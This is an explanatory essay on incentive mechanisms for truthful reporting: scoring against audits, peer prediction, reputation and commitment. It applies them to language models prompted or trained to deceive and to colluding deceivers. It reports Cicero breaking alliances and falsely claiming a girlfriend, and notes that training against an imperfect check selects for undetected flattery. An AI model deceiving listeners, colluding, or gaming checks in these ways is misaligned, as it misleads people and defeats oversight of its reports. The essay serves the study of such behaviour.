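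Imperfect checks cause a more serious problem when the speaker is learning, because the detection rate can fall during training. Suppose the professor can flatter weak students in ten different ways, and the checker always catches nine of them and never the tenth. If the professor starts by using all ten equally often, the checker catches 90% of the flattery. Training then discourages the nine that lead to penalties and reinforces the tenth, until the checker catches nothing. A larger penalty only speeds this up. Training against a check favours any report the check accepts, whether or not it is honest. A designer should therefore measure the detection rate again on letters from the trained professor, using a separate check that was not used in training.

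## Comparing reports with one another when the truth is unavailable

Even a rare audit needs some way to find out the truth, and sometimes there isn't one because the question is a matter of taste, the outcome is decades away, or nobody can check the speaker's work. A designer can still compare different speakers' reports on the same thing, such as two professors' assessments of a student they have both taught. Peer prediction uses this comparison by rewarding each speaker according to how its report relates to the others.

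Suppose two referees each judge a student correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. As before, one student in three is strong. For now, the referees don't care who gets hired. If both are honest, their reports on a student combine with these probabilities:

| | Referee B says "strong" | Referee B says "weak" |
|---|---|---|
| Referee A says "strong" | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Referee A says "weak" | 0.16 | 0.44 |

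The top left entry adds the strong students whom both judge correctly (1/3 × 0.8 × 0.8) to the weak students whom both misjudge (2/3 × 0.2 × 0.2).

### Paying for agreement

The obvious scheme pays each referee 1 whenever the two agree. Honest referees agree 0.24 + 0.44 = 68% of the time. A referee who thinks a student is strong expects the other to agree with probability 0.24/0.40 = 60%, and one who thinks a student is weak expects agreement with probability 73%. In both cases a referee can't gain by misreporting if the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

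Unfortunately, truthful reporting isn't the equilibrium that pays the most. If both referees always say "weak", they agree every time and earn 1 instead of 0.68. Neither can gain by changing their report alone, and the employer learns nothing from them.

When strong students are rare, honesty isn't even an equilibrium. If only one in ten is strong, a referee who thinks a student is strong expects the other referee to agree 38% of the time, so it does better to say "weak". With these referees, this happens whenever fewer than one student in five is strong. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem with online sellers. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a buyer paid for agreement would not report the bad experience.

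They fix this by treating each report as a forecast of the other referee's report and paying for it according to a proper scoring rule. When one student in ten is strong, the designer reads "strong" as a 38% forecast that the other referee will also say "strong", and "weak" as a 22% forecast. Under the log score, a referee who thinks a student is strong expects a score of −0.67 for saying so and −0.74 for saying "weak". The referee doesn't have to calculate anything, but the designer must know how common strong students are and how accurate the referees are.

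The repair makes honesty an equilibrium again, but both referees can still score higher by always saying "weak". With one strong student in three, honest referees average −0.62 each. If both always say "weak", the designer treats each report as a 73% forecast that the other referee will say "weak". That forecast is always right, so each referee gets ln 0.73 = −0.31.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

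*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a method for larger groups in which each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method gives the highest scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted, even if they are not the most common answers.

For example, suppose many referees judge each student, and each referee recognises 40% of strong students and mistakes 10% of weak students for strong. When a student is strong, most referees say "weak". But the referees who say "strong" expect 30% of the others to agree with them, while those who say "weak" expect only 17.5% to say "strong". On average, the referees predict that about 23% will say "strong". Because 40% actually do, the correct minority gets the higher score. The designer doesn't need to know any of these numbers in advance.

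*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. It reports that the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and that paying people by their scores led to more truthful answers. Lehmann (2024) reviewed this family of methods and concluded that most are too complicated to explain easily to participants, which makes them hard to validate. Software agents don't need the explanation because they learn from their scores, but they need enough scores to learn from.

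### The determinant of the report table

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that gives nothing for constant answers and doesn't require predictions or prior knowledge. It uses the determinant of the table of joint reports. For a two-by-two table, this is the product of the two entries where the referees agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree:

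0.24 × 0.44 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.08

If a referee always says "weak", its row for "strong" contains only zeros, so the determinant is 0. Coin flips also give 0.

With two labels and independent mistakes, the determinant splits into factors:

determinant = (share of strong students × share of weak students) × A's informativeness × B's informativeness

= 2/9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.08

A referee's informativeness is the chance that it calls a strong student "strong" minus the chance that it calls a weak student "strong", here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Lin and colleagues' honesty score is the absolute value of this difference. Distorting its judgments can only reduce the size of the difference, unless the referee swaps the labels.

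| Referee A | Referee B | Agreement | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 68% | 0.08 |
| Says "strong" for half of the students it thinks weak | Honest | 54% | 0.04 |
| Always "weak" | Honest | 60% | 0 |
| Always "weak" | Always "weak" | 100% | 0 |
| Swaps the labels | Honest | 32% | −0.08 |
| Swaps the labels | Swaps the labels | 68% | 0.08 |

The designer sees only a limited number of reports, so it has to estimate the determinant. Kong's mechanism divides the students into two groups, counts the reports in each group, and pays the product of the two groups' determinants. On average, this payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. The mechanism needs at least two students in each group, or more if there are more than two labels.

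Four students are enough in theory, but the payment is then very noisy. With two students in a group, the determinant of the counts is 1, 0 or −1. Two honest referees get 0 for about 93% of batches of four students, and their average is only 0.026 per batch. It would take over 400 batches for that average to be two standard errors above zero. Larger batches reduce the noise.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove that no useful measure of this kind works with a fixed batch of three or fewer two-label tasks. With four or five tasks, only the determinant measure works, and with six or more, others do too. They also derive the least noisy way to estimate the determinant measure from a fixed batch. The better-known Shannon mutual information rewards honesty in principle, but no fixed number of tasks gives an unbiased estimate of it (*Limits of Finite-Sample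 Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, 2026).

### What the determinant doesn't settle

The last two rows of the table show that swapping the labels changes at most the sign of the determinant. The payment multiplies two determinants, so the signs cancel, and a referee who always swaps "strong" and "weak" earns as much as an honest one. The payment therefore identifies the truth only up to relabelling.

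That matters less for invented symbols, which never had a correct reading, but the listener still has to find out which symbol marks strong students. The designer can work this out from a few students of known quality. An honest referee labels about 80% of students correctly, and one who swaps the labels gets about 20% right. If the designer tests a referee on eleven known students and chooses the reading based on whether it gets most of them right, the chance of choosing the wrong one is about 1%.

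Kong proves that truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning it earns at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the other referees do. But it earns strictly more only if some other referee's reports are informative. If referee B always says "weak", every strategy earns A 0, and A has no reason to be honest. The uninformative equilibrium therefore still exists. It no longer earns more than honesty, but a learning agent in that equilibrium gets no signal that would move it away.

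The payment must also outweigh whatever the speaker gains by lying. Suppose referee A again earns 1 per hire, and a trusting employer hires everyone A praises. When honest, A praises 40% of students, so praising everyone brings 0.6 more hires per student. If the designer pays w times the squared determinant for each student, A earns 0.0064w per student from the designer by being honest and nothing by praising everyone, so w must be at least 94 to offset the gain from lying.

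At that weight, what A learns still depends on where it starts. The reward for informativeness depends on its square, so each further lie reduces that reward by less than the one before. Small updates lead A towards honesty if it starts out praising fewer than half of the students it thinks weak, and towards praising everyone if it starts above half. Doubling the weight raises this threshold to about three quarters. A designer would therefore do well to start from an honest code.

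### Language models that judge one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant payment to language models. A generator model answers questions, and three discriminator models label each answer correct or incorrect. Each discriminator receives a determinant payment computed by comparing its reports with those of the other two. The generator is told to produce either a correct or an incorrect answer, and it earns a reward when the discriminators' majority verdict matches that instruction.

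The method extracts each model's probabilities for its possible answers and adjusts them in proportion to the payments, without retraining the model. It repeats this for ten rounds on batches of eight questions. All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on two sets of school science questions (ARC), a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

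| Questions | Best discriminator alone, before | Majority vote, before | Best rival method | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 9.2% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains over the earlier majority vote are large, but much of that vote's weakness came from two discriminators that were far less accurate than the third on most questions. The gain over the best discriminator alone is 1 to 8 percentage points. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

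Chen and colleagues state that truthful reporting maximises a discriminator's payment whatever the others do. No other strategy earns more, but their proof shows that honesty earns strictly more only when another discriminator is truthful. Even then, a discriminator that consistently swaps the labels can earn just as much. They address this by keeping each policy close to a truthful starting point.

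They also prove that the discriminators converge to honest reports, assuming the reward is concave (curves downwards) near the truthful policy. For a discriminator that treats all questions alike, the expected payment is a square, which curves upwards, so the proof doesn't seem to cover this case. Honesty is still a local maximum when the other discriminators are informative, so nearby policies may well move towards it.

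None of these discriminators gained anything by calling a wrong answer right. The experiment is therefore a useful test of whether models can use one another's reports to correct their mistakes, but it doesn't test whether the reward can keep a model truthful when it would gain by misleading.

### Predicting one answer from another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used models that do mislead, and full written answers in place of labels. Their method gives each answer a score in three steps:

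1. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely another participant (the target) is to write the answer it actually wrote.
2. The expert reads the answer of the participant being scored (the source) and makes the estimate again.
3. The source earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

The source earns ln 3 = 1.10 if its answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability to 0.1. The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, whereas a false answer tells the expert little about what others will write. In practice, the expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, to learn how each tends to respond.

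Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium under this score and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. This is because a source's average score equals the Shannon mutual information between its answer and the target's, and rewriting the source's answer cannot increase it.

The proof also assumes that the expert interprets answers according to how participants actually use them. In the referee example, honest reports earn an average of 0.056. If both referees always say "weak" and the expert accounts for this, they earn 0. But an expert that still treats reports as honest would raise its estimate of "weak" from 60% to 73% each time, and the referees would earn 0.20. A designer who uses a fixed expert therefore has to watch for uninformative answers that earn more than honest ones.

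The other theorem does not assume shared beliefs. If participants and experts come from the same population and there are enough of both, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, because a lie tailored to one listener's beliefs fails on the others. With the two-referee odds, beliefs that differ by at most a factor of two, and a 95% chance that nobody can gain more than 0.01 by lying, the formula gives about 8,800 participants and as many experts. Smaller pools may also work, since this number is sufficient but not necessary.

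### Restoring truthfulness with a tiny expert

The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, one of them prompted to deceive, and SmolLM-135M, about one sixtieth of their size, as the expert. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 covering 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score and never using the correct answers.

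This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model to rate the answers directly, even when the rating model had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, which suggests that it restored the model's tendency to give correct answers more than it taught the model anything new.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of its judge. Peer prediction did better as the size gap widened, including at gaps of over 100 times. They explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more than that of a strong expert, which can solve the problem itself. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead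 people as a result of ordinary training on human feedback.

Conversely, strong experts can be harmful. Another test used four models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters as participants. The table shows how the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
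| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the negative ones mean that the largest experts tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. The expert's size isn't the only factor. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest one scored higher on about 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers before choosing one.

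### Collusion

The theorems above consider one speaker who lies while the others stay honest. Speakers who lie together are harder to deter. Kong's mechanism assumes that referees don't communicate and that each bases its reports only on its own judgment of the student. Suppose both instead report "strong" whenever a student's surname starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. If half of the students have such surnames, the determinant is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, about three times its value when both referees are honest, and the payment is almost ten times as large. Gao and colleagues worried about a similar shortcut in peer grading, where students can all grade on essay length.

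Learning agents could find such a shortcut without discussing it if each update rewards whatever they both happen to report. They would first need to drift towards the same feature, which is more likely when they share a starting point or train together for a long time.

Qiu and colleagues tested a weaker form of collusion by increasing the number of deceptive models among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models mostly still scored better, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to deception would on the whole have lowered its score.

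Rewarding answers that resemble the majority's doesn't fully explain the method's results. Qiu and colleagues tested it with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and weaker experts still resisted deception better. But the deceivers were only prompted to be false and convincing. Deceivers trained to coordinate against the score would be a much harder test.

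### Shared mistakes

Honest speakers who make the same mistakes can cause the same problem. Suppose both referees learned from the same misleading textbook. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they are wrong about the same students. They now agree on every student, and the determinant rises from 0.08 to 0.24.

Suppose each could switch to a better method that is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The determinant would be only 0.14 if both switched and 0.11 if one switched alone. The payment therefore discourages them from correcting the textbook's errors, even though neither wants to mislead anyone.

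This is a serious concern for language models, which often learn from overlapping text. Chen and colleagues assume that their discriminators' reports are independent given the truth, because each model runs separately. But models that run separately can still have learned the same errors, and in these experiments the generator and one of the discriminators were the same Qwen model. In one published example, the generator gave a mouse running from a coyote as an example of learned behaviour. All three discriminators accepted this wrong answer at first, and two still accepted it after ten rounds. Shared mistakes don't always persist, though. In another example, all three discriminators rejected a right answer at first but accepted it by the end.

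Qiu and colleagues' results by subject are also consistent with the problem. Average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because participants' beliefs differ less in scientific and technical subjects. Shared misconceptions, which are probably more common in general knowledge than in mathematics, could also explain the pattern, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

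A designer can check whether referees share mistakes by mixing in a few questions with known answers and comparing how often the referees are right with how often they agree. Two referees who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of students if their mistakes are independent. If they agree on 90%, they share most of their mistakes, and the designer should replace one of them with a referee trained on different data or give more weight to the known answers.

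## Using reputation across repeated encounters

Scores, fines and peer comparisons all require a designer who can pay or charge the speaker. But if the professor will write to the same employer again, the employer can impose its own penalty by refusing to believe later letters.

### How much future business deters a lie

Suppose the professor writes one letter per round and the employer hires whoever gets praise. After each hire, the employer finds out whether the student was strong. The first time praise turns out to be false, the employer permanently stops believing the professor. Each round of waiting multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, a discount factor below 1, which we can also read as the chance that the relationship survives another round.

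An honest professor earns 1/3 per round on average, so its future earnings are worth

(1/3) × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = (1/3) × δ/(1 − δ)

Praising a weak student gains 1 now and loses all of this. The professor therefore stays honest if

(1/3) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 3/4

The professor can expect to write δ/(1 − δ) more letters. Each is worth 1/3, so three of them balance the gain from one lie. If lies are discovered only with probability d, the expected loss is multiplied by d and the condition becomes δ ≥ 3/(3 + d).

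| Chance that a lie comes to light | Smallest discount factor for honesty | Expected future letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6/7 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 12/13 | 12 |
| 1/10 | 30/31 | 30 |

The employer's threat is believable because carrying it out puts both sides in the uninformative equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But they could also start in that equilibrium and never leave it, so repetition makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it.

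Reputation also makes a lie's later harm count in the professor's training. In the unmodified game, the professor's update ignored this harm, which came through the employer's learning. With reputation, the employer reacts to the professor's record within a single training episode, so lost hires reduce the professor's own total reward. This works only if an episode covers many letters and the training algorithm uses a high enough discount factor. Training on one letter at a time amounts to setting δ to 0. MONA, which gives an agent no credit for later consequences, would also remove the professor's reason to protect its reputation.

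### Bad luck and new names

Strong students sometimes do badly in a job. If one in ten does, an honest professor loses the employer's trust for good after 30 letters on average. At a discount factor of 0.9, the professor's expected earnings fall from 3.33 to 2.56.

Suspending trust temporarily does less damage than ending it permanently. With a perfect record and the same discount factor, four rounds without trust lower the professor's payoff by 1.03, which is more than the gain from a lie. If the record misclassifies a tenth of the strong students and a tenth of the weak ones, the suspension has to last six rounds, and an honest professor can expect to earn 2.92. A temporary suspension is also better for the employer, which goes without useful letters for only a few rounds.

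A professor who can return under a new name escapes either punishment. Employers can respond by ignoring a newcomer's first four letters, which makes starting over as bad for the professor as the four-round suspension. But this also cuts an honest newcomer's expected earnings from 3.33 to 2.19. A software agent may be able to open a new account for almost nothing, so a designer would do better to tie each name to something hard to replace, such as a deposit or a verified owner.

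### Spending a good name at the end

If both sides know which letter is last, the professor has no reason to be honest in it, and the employer ignores it. The professor then has no future trust to protect when writing the second-to-last letter, so the employer ignores that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier letter.

The employer can still trust the professor when both know when their encounters will end, if the employer is unsure of the professor's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that trust.

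In the letter game, suppose the employer thinks the professor is equally likely to be honest by nature or an opportunist. Even if an opportunist praises everyone in the last letter, a praised student is still as likely to be strong as weak, which is just enough for the employer to hire. A trusted last letter is therefore worth 1 to the opportunist. Suppose also that the opportunist doesn't discount the future. When it writes about a weak student with two letters left after this one, honesty preserves future gains of 4/3, while lying gains 1. With one letter left, both choices are worth 1, and in the last letter the opportunist lies.

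An opportunist can thus have the same clean record as an honest professor until almost the end, and the employer can't tell them apart from their records. A designer can avoid announcing the end, for instance by giving each letter the same small chance of being the last, so that the professor always has some future trust to lose.

### When a reputation for honesty is sure to pay

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, ask when a patient speaker is rewarded for honesty in every equilibrium. In their main model, a firm faces a new customer each time, announces what it will do, and then acts. Customers think the firm may be an honest type, which chooses its announcements strategically but always keeps its word. They can see whether the firm kept its word in the past.

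This isn't enough to guarantee a good outcome. Customers may believe that only a cheat would promise high quality. An honest firm then does best to promise low quality and deliver it. Nobody buys, and nothing ever contradicts the customers' belief.

The bad outcome disappears if each action is occasionally the only one available. A contractor may be ill and unable to do good work, or may face an inspection that rules out bad work. An honest contractor must sometimes promise high quality, so customers can't treat the promise as proof of cheating. Whenever they distrust a promise that the contractor then keeps, they become more confident that the contractor is honest. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this learning limits the expected number of rounds of distrust, so a sufficiently patient contractor earns nearly as much as if it could commit to its best action each time.

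The result extends to a firm that reports the quality of its product, which is closer to writing letters. If we treat the professor as such a firm, but with no choice of effort, the professor is guaranteed a payoff of nearly 1/3 per student in every equilibrium. An honest professor has to praise some students, because a third of them are strong.

The guarantee depends on later employers learning whether each past letter was true, even when nobody acted on it. If employers never hire students whose letters they distrust, nobody discovers that those letters were accurate, and the writer can't build a reputation. A few audits of rejected students could supply this evidence.

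### Trust without complete honesty

A speaker can have a good reputation even if some of its letters are false. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) analyses a repeated game with the same payoffs as the letter game. The speaker meets a new listener each round, and listeners see all past messages and facts. The speaker suffers a psychological penalty for lying, which is always smaller than the 1 it gains from a hire. Only the speaker knows how large the penalty is.

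With one strong student in three, Pei's formula for the most that a very patient professor can earn in equilibrium becomes

1/3 + (highest cost employers think possible − actual cost)/(2 + highest cost)

If employers know the professor's cost of lying, the second term is zero and the professor earns at most 1/3, the same as with honest letters. If the professor doesn't mind lying but employers think the cost could be as high as 0.5, the professor can earn 0.53. As the highest cost employers consider possible approaches 1, the most the professor can earn rises to 2/3, which is what a binding promise that allowed some undeserved praise could earn. At that point, half of the students hired on the professor's letters are weak, and employers make no profit from the letters.

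The professor achieves this by building trust, exploiting it and then rebuilding it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the type most reluctant to lie sometimes lies while employers are still learning, so one exposed lie doesn't tell employers for certain which type they face. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) also shows that reputation can produce some of the outcomes of binding promises when lying slightly lowers the speaker's payoff.

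These are the best equilibria for the professor, and learning agents might not find them. Still, a designer shouldn't take steady trust as a sign of complete honesty, because the employer may know that some of the praise is false but have just enough reason to act on it.

### Who reports on the speaker

We have assumed so far that every employer knows how earlier students turned out, but in practice someone has to report it. An employer who hired a weak student gains little by warning others, and might prefer that competitors keep trusting the professor.

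Jurca and Faltings distinguish markets where a provider treats all clients alike, as a web service does, from markets where the provider decides how much care to take with each one, as a barber does. In the first kind, one client's experience predicts another's, so peer prediction payments can reward honest ratings. In the second, one bad shave is weak evidence about the next, and the same payments may fail to do so. The professor is more like the barber, because a professor can overpraise students to one employer while describing them honestly to another.

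For the second kind of market, they propose first letting the provider admit a failure and refund the client. The client gives feedback only if the provider claims success. If the client then reports bad service, one of them must be lying, so the provider's reputation suffers and the client pays a small fine. In one equilibrium, providers always take care and admit accidents, because an unhappy client would leave. This protects honest providers from bad luck, since an admitted accident costs them a refund but doesn't hurt their reputation.

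There are also worse equilibria, in which a client without a good alternative keeps quiet about occasional cheating because complaining costs it money. Jurca and Faltings show that a client can limit the cheating by building a reputation for complaining. If it complains every time it is cheated, despite the fine, the provider eventually learns that it can't cheat this client without drawing a complaint. This is worth the fines only if the client uses the same provider often enough.

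### False accusations

The fine also has to discourage false complaints. An employer that wants the best students for itself could gain by destroying the professor's reputation with other employers. The fine has to be larger than that gain but smaller than what a misled employer gains by complaining, and there may be no such amount.

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) studies agents that have little information except what they say about one another. Three agents talk in pairs about how honest one of the three is. One tells the truth 97% of the time, another 80% and the third 14%. A listener judges each statement by how honest the speaker seems and how well the statement fits the listener's own opinion. Liars also reveal that they are lying in about a tenth of their lies.

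In 100 runs, the most honest agent's reputation averaged only about 0.65, slightly below that of the agent that told the truth 80% of the time. Its reputation tended to be either above 0.9 or close to 0.3. The other agents often took it for a liar because it kept contradicting what they believed.

The least honest agent averaged 0.2, but its average rose to 0.4 when it never admitted its dishonesty and often praised itself. It did better still when it also flattered the others and talked mostly to the agent with the lower reputation. When it instead concentrated on lying about its rivals, one of them lost much of its standing in the run the researchers describe, but the dishonest agent gained little.

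Repetition could also make a sceptical listener less suspicious. These listeners suspect a lie when a message is more surprising than the messages they usually hear. Hearing many extreme claims gets them used to more surprising messages, so later claims seem more credible. Listeners who shared information honestly with each other resisted this somewhat better, though one of them lost the others' trust and became more gullible than before.

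Enßlin and colleagues describe the simulation as a toy model, and its agents follow fixed strategies instead of learning new ones. The simulation shows that gossip can rank agents in the wrong order, but not how often this would happen elsewhere. A designer can reduce the danger by recording how hired students performed instead of what people say about the professor.

### Agents that learn to use reputations

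Even when theory shows that an honest equilibrium exists, learning agents still have to reach it. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested this with ten agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. The agents met in random pairs, and each could give up 1 unit of reward to give its partner a larger benefit. Each agent could see its partner's label, which was either 0 or 1.

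A central judge updated the labels using a rule that works well in theory. An agent got label 1 (good) for helping a good partner or refusing to help a bad one. With a benefit of 5, evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation, but the Q-learners did hardly better than with a useless rule that labelled everyone bad. Even with a benefit of 10, they cooperated only about 40% of the time. Most learned to ignore the labels and never help, which is still an equilibrium under the better rule.

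The researchers tried two remedies. The first added fixed agents that helped only partners with a good label, and the learners reliably cooperated when these agents made up 20% of the population. The second based part of each agent's reward on how well its policy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some agents learned to help those labelled 1 and others to help those labelled 0. A reputation label, like an invented symbol, has no shared meaning until agents agree on how to use it. Combining the remedies produced at least 90% cooperation with only 5% fixed agents.

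Learning to judge was harder. When a randomly chosen agent assigned the labels and received no reward for labelling well, the learners went back to never helping. With fixed agents as half of the population, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Adding the self-play reward raised it to 80%.

Two recent papers report higher cooperation, but they build reputation into the agents' rewards. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) had agents form opinions of those they observed and average these with their neighbours' opinions. In a game where defecting always earned an agent 1 more than cooperating, agents without reputations defected consistently, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. The reward included the agent's reputation, from −1 to 1, so moving from the worst reputation to the best was worth twice the gain from defecting. This shows that agents respond when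 they are rewarded directly for reputation, but it is weaker evidence that the prospect of future trust is enough to make them cooperate.

In a second game, agents harvested apples that stopped growing back in any area they had picked clean. Reputation more than doubled the average harvest. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the largest harvest but a less equal distribution, possibly because agents with a bad reputation had nowhere to rebuild it. Wu also assumes that agents pass on their opinions truthfully, so the experiment doesn't test false accusations.

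Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid. The better the reputations in an agent's neighbourhood, the more its reward depended on its neighbours' payoffs instead of its own. All the agents could learn to cooperate when the temptation to defect was at most 0.42, but cooperation collapsed abruptly somewhat above that level. At 0.47, some runs reached about 80% cooperation and others reached none, even with the same settings. Cooperation also needed slow learning and a high discount factor, which fits the calculation for the professor.

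None of these agents reports a private fact. Their partners can see whether they helped, but someone has to compare a letter with the truth to find out whether it was honest. The experiments therefore show how learners respond to reputations, but not whether reputations would make their messages truthful.

### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move simultaneously. Their agents could agree in pairs either to leave each other alone on the next turn or to make specific moves. Agents that negotiated and kept their agreements won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate.

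This made them easy to exploit. An agent that accepted agreements and then chose whatever move looked best, assuming its partners would keep their side, won two to three times as often as they did.

The researchers tested two responses. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement. This greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements and sometimes eliminated it. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves according to

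own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning

When these sanctioning agents were in the majority, habitual offenders won less often than they did.

Kramár and colleagues then tuned an offender to choose when to break its agreements. It kept them until the expected gain from breaking one was large enough and its opponents were too weak to retaliate effectively. The table shows how it performed against six sanctioning agents.

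| Result | Agreements to keep the peace | Agreements on specific moves |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins, relative to a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after breaking an agreement | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The tuned offender behaves much like the opportunist with one or two letters left to write. It waits until its opponents are already weak before breaking an agreement, so its high win rate after a break doesn't mean that the break causes most of those wins. Its small overall advantage is the better measure of what it gains.

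That advantage might be larger for an offender free to learn a whole new strategy, because the researchers tuned only two thresholds and left the agents' networks unchanged. Agents could also win more games by leaving the punishing to others, since punishing hurts their own results. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, and further learning could gradually erode both the punishments and the promises. They suggest having the same agents play several games together, so that a betrayal late in one game would have consequences in the next.

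These agents' agreements also had an exact meaning, and everyone could see on the next turn whether a player had kept them. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy system, by contrast, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Its developers wanted it to be honest, but according to *AI Deception* (2023), it broke agreements once an alliance no longer helped it win. When a player asked where it had been during an absence, it replied as if it were a person with a girlfriend. Sanctions for broken agreements wouldn't have deterred that lie, because no one could have detected it from the board.

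## Binding the speaker to an announced policy

A reputation takes many letters to build, but if the professor could bind itself in advance to a policy the employer knows, even its first letter would be worth reading. Economists call this commitment. A professor that is free to choose its policy can earn twice as much as one that commits to complete honesty, but the extra comes out of the employer's share.

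### The most profitable promise

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a speaker who announces a policy before learning the facts and can't depart from it. The listener knows the policy, uses Bayes's rule to work out what each message implies, and then does what is best for itself.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order, and the law requires a full report of the result. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with one that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even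 though the judge knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The letter game works the same way. Suppose the professor promises to praise a share p of strong students and a share q of weak ones. Hiring everyone who gets praise earns the employer

(1/3)p − (2/3)q

per student, so it follows the letters only if q is at most half of p. The professor earns (1/3)p + (2/3)q, which is highest when it praises every strong student and half of the weak ones. Praise then means a 50% chance that the student is strong. The professor gets 2/3 and the employer gets 0, against 1/3 each under honesty. At exactly one half, the employer is indifferent about hiring, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it then does what the speaker prefers. A professor who praised 49% of weak students wouldn't need that assumption and would still earn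 0.66.

In general, you can find the best promise by plotting the speaker's payoff against the listener's belief. Messages can move the belief up or down, but its average has to stay at the original probability. Here, the listener's belief is 1/2 for two thirds of the students and 0 for the rest, which averages 1/3. A speaker with commitment can therefore reach any point on a straight line between two points of the plot. The professor's payoff steps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, and the line from the bottom left corner to the top of the step has a height of 2/3 at the original probability of 1/3. Cheap talk can only fill in dips in the plot, and this plot has none, so the professor got 0 with cheap talk.

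Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other communication game with the same payoffs gives the speaker more than commitment does. The professor can therefore get at most 2/3, the figure that the best reputation equilibria approached.

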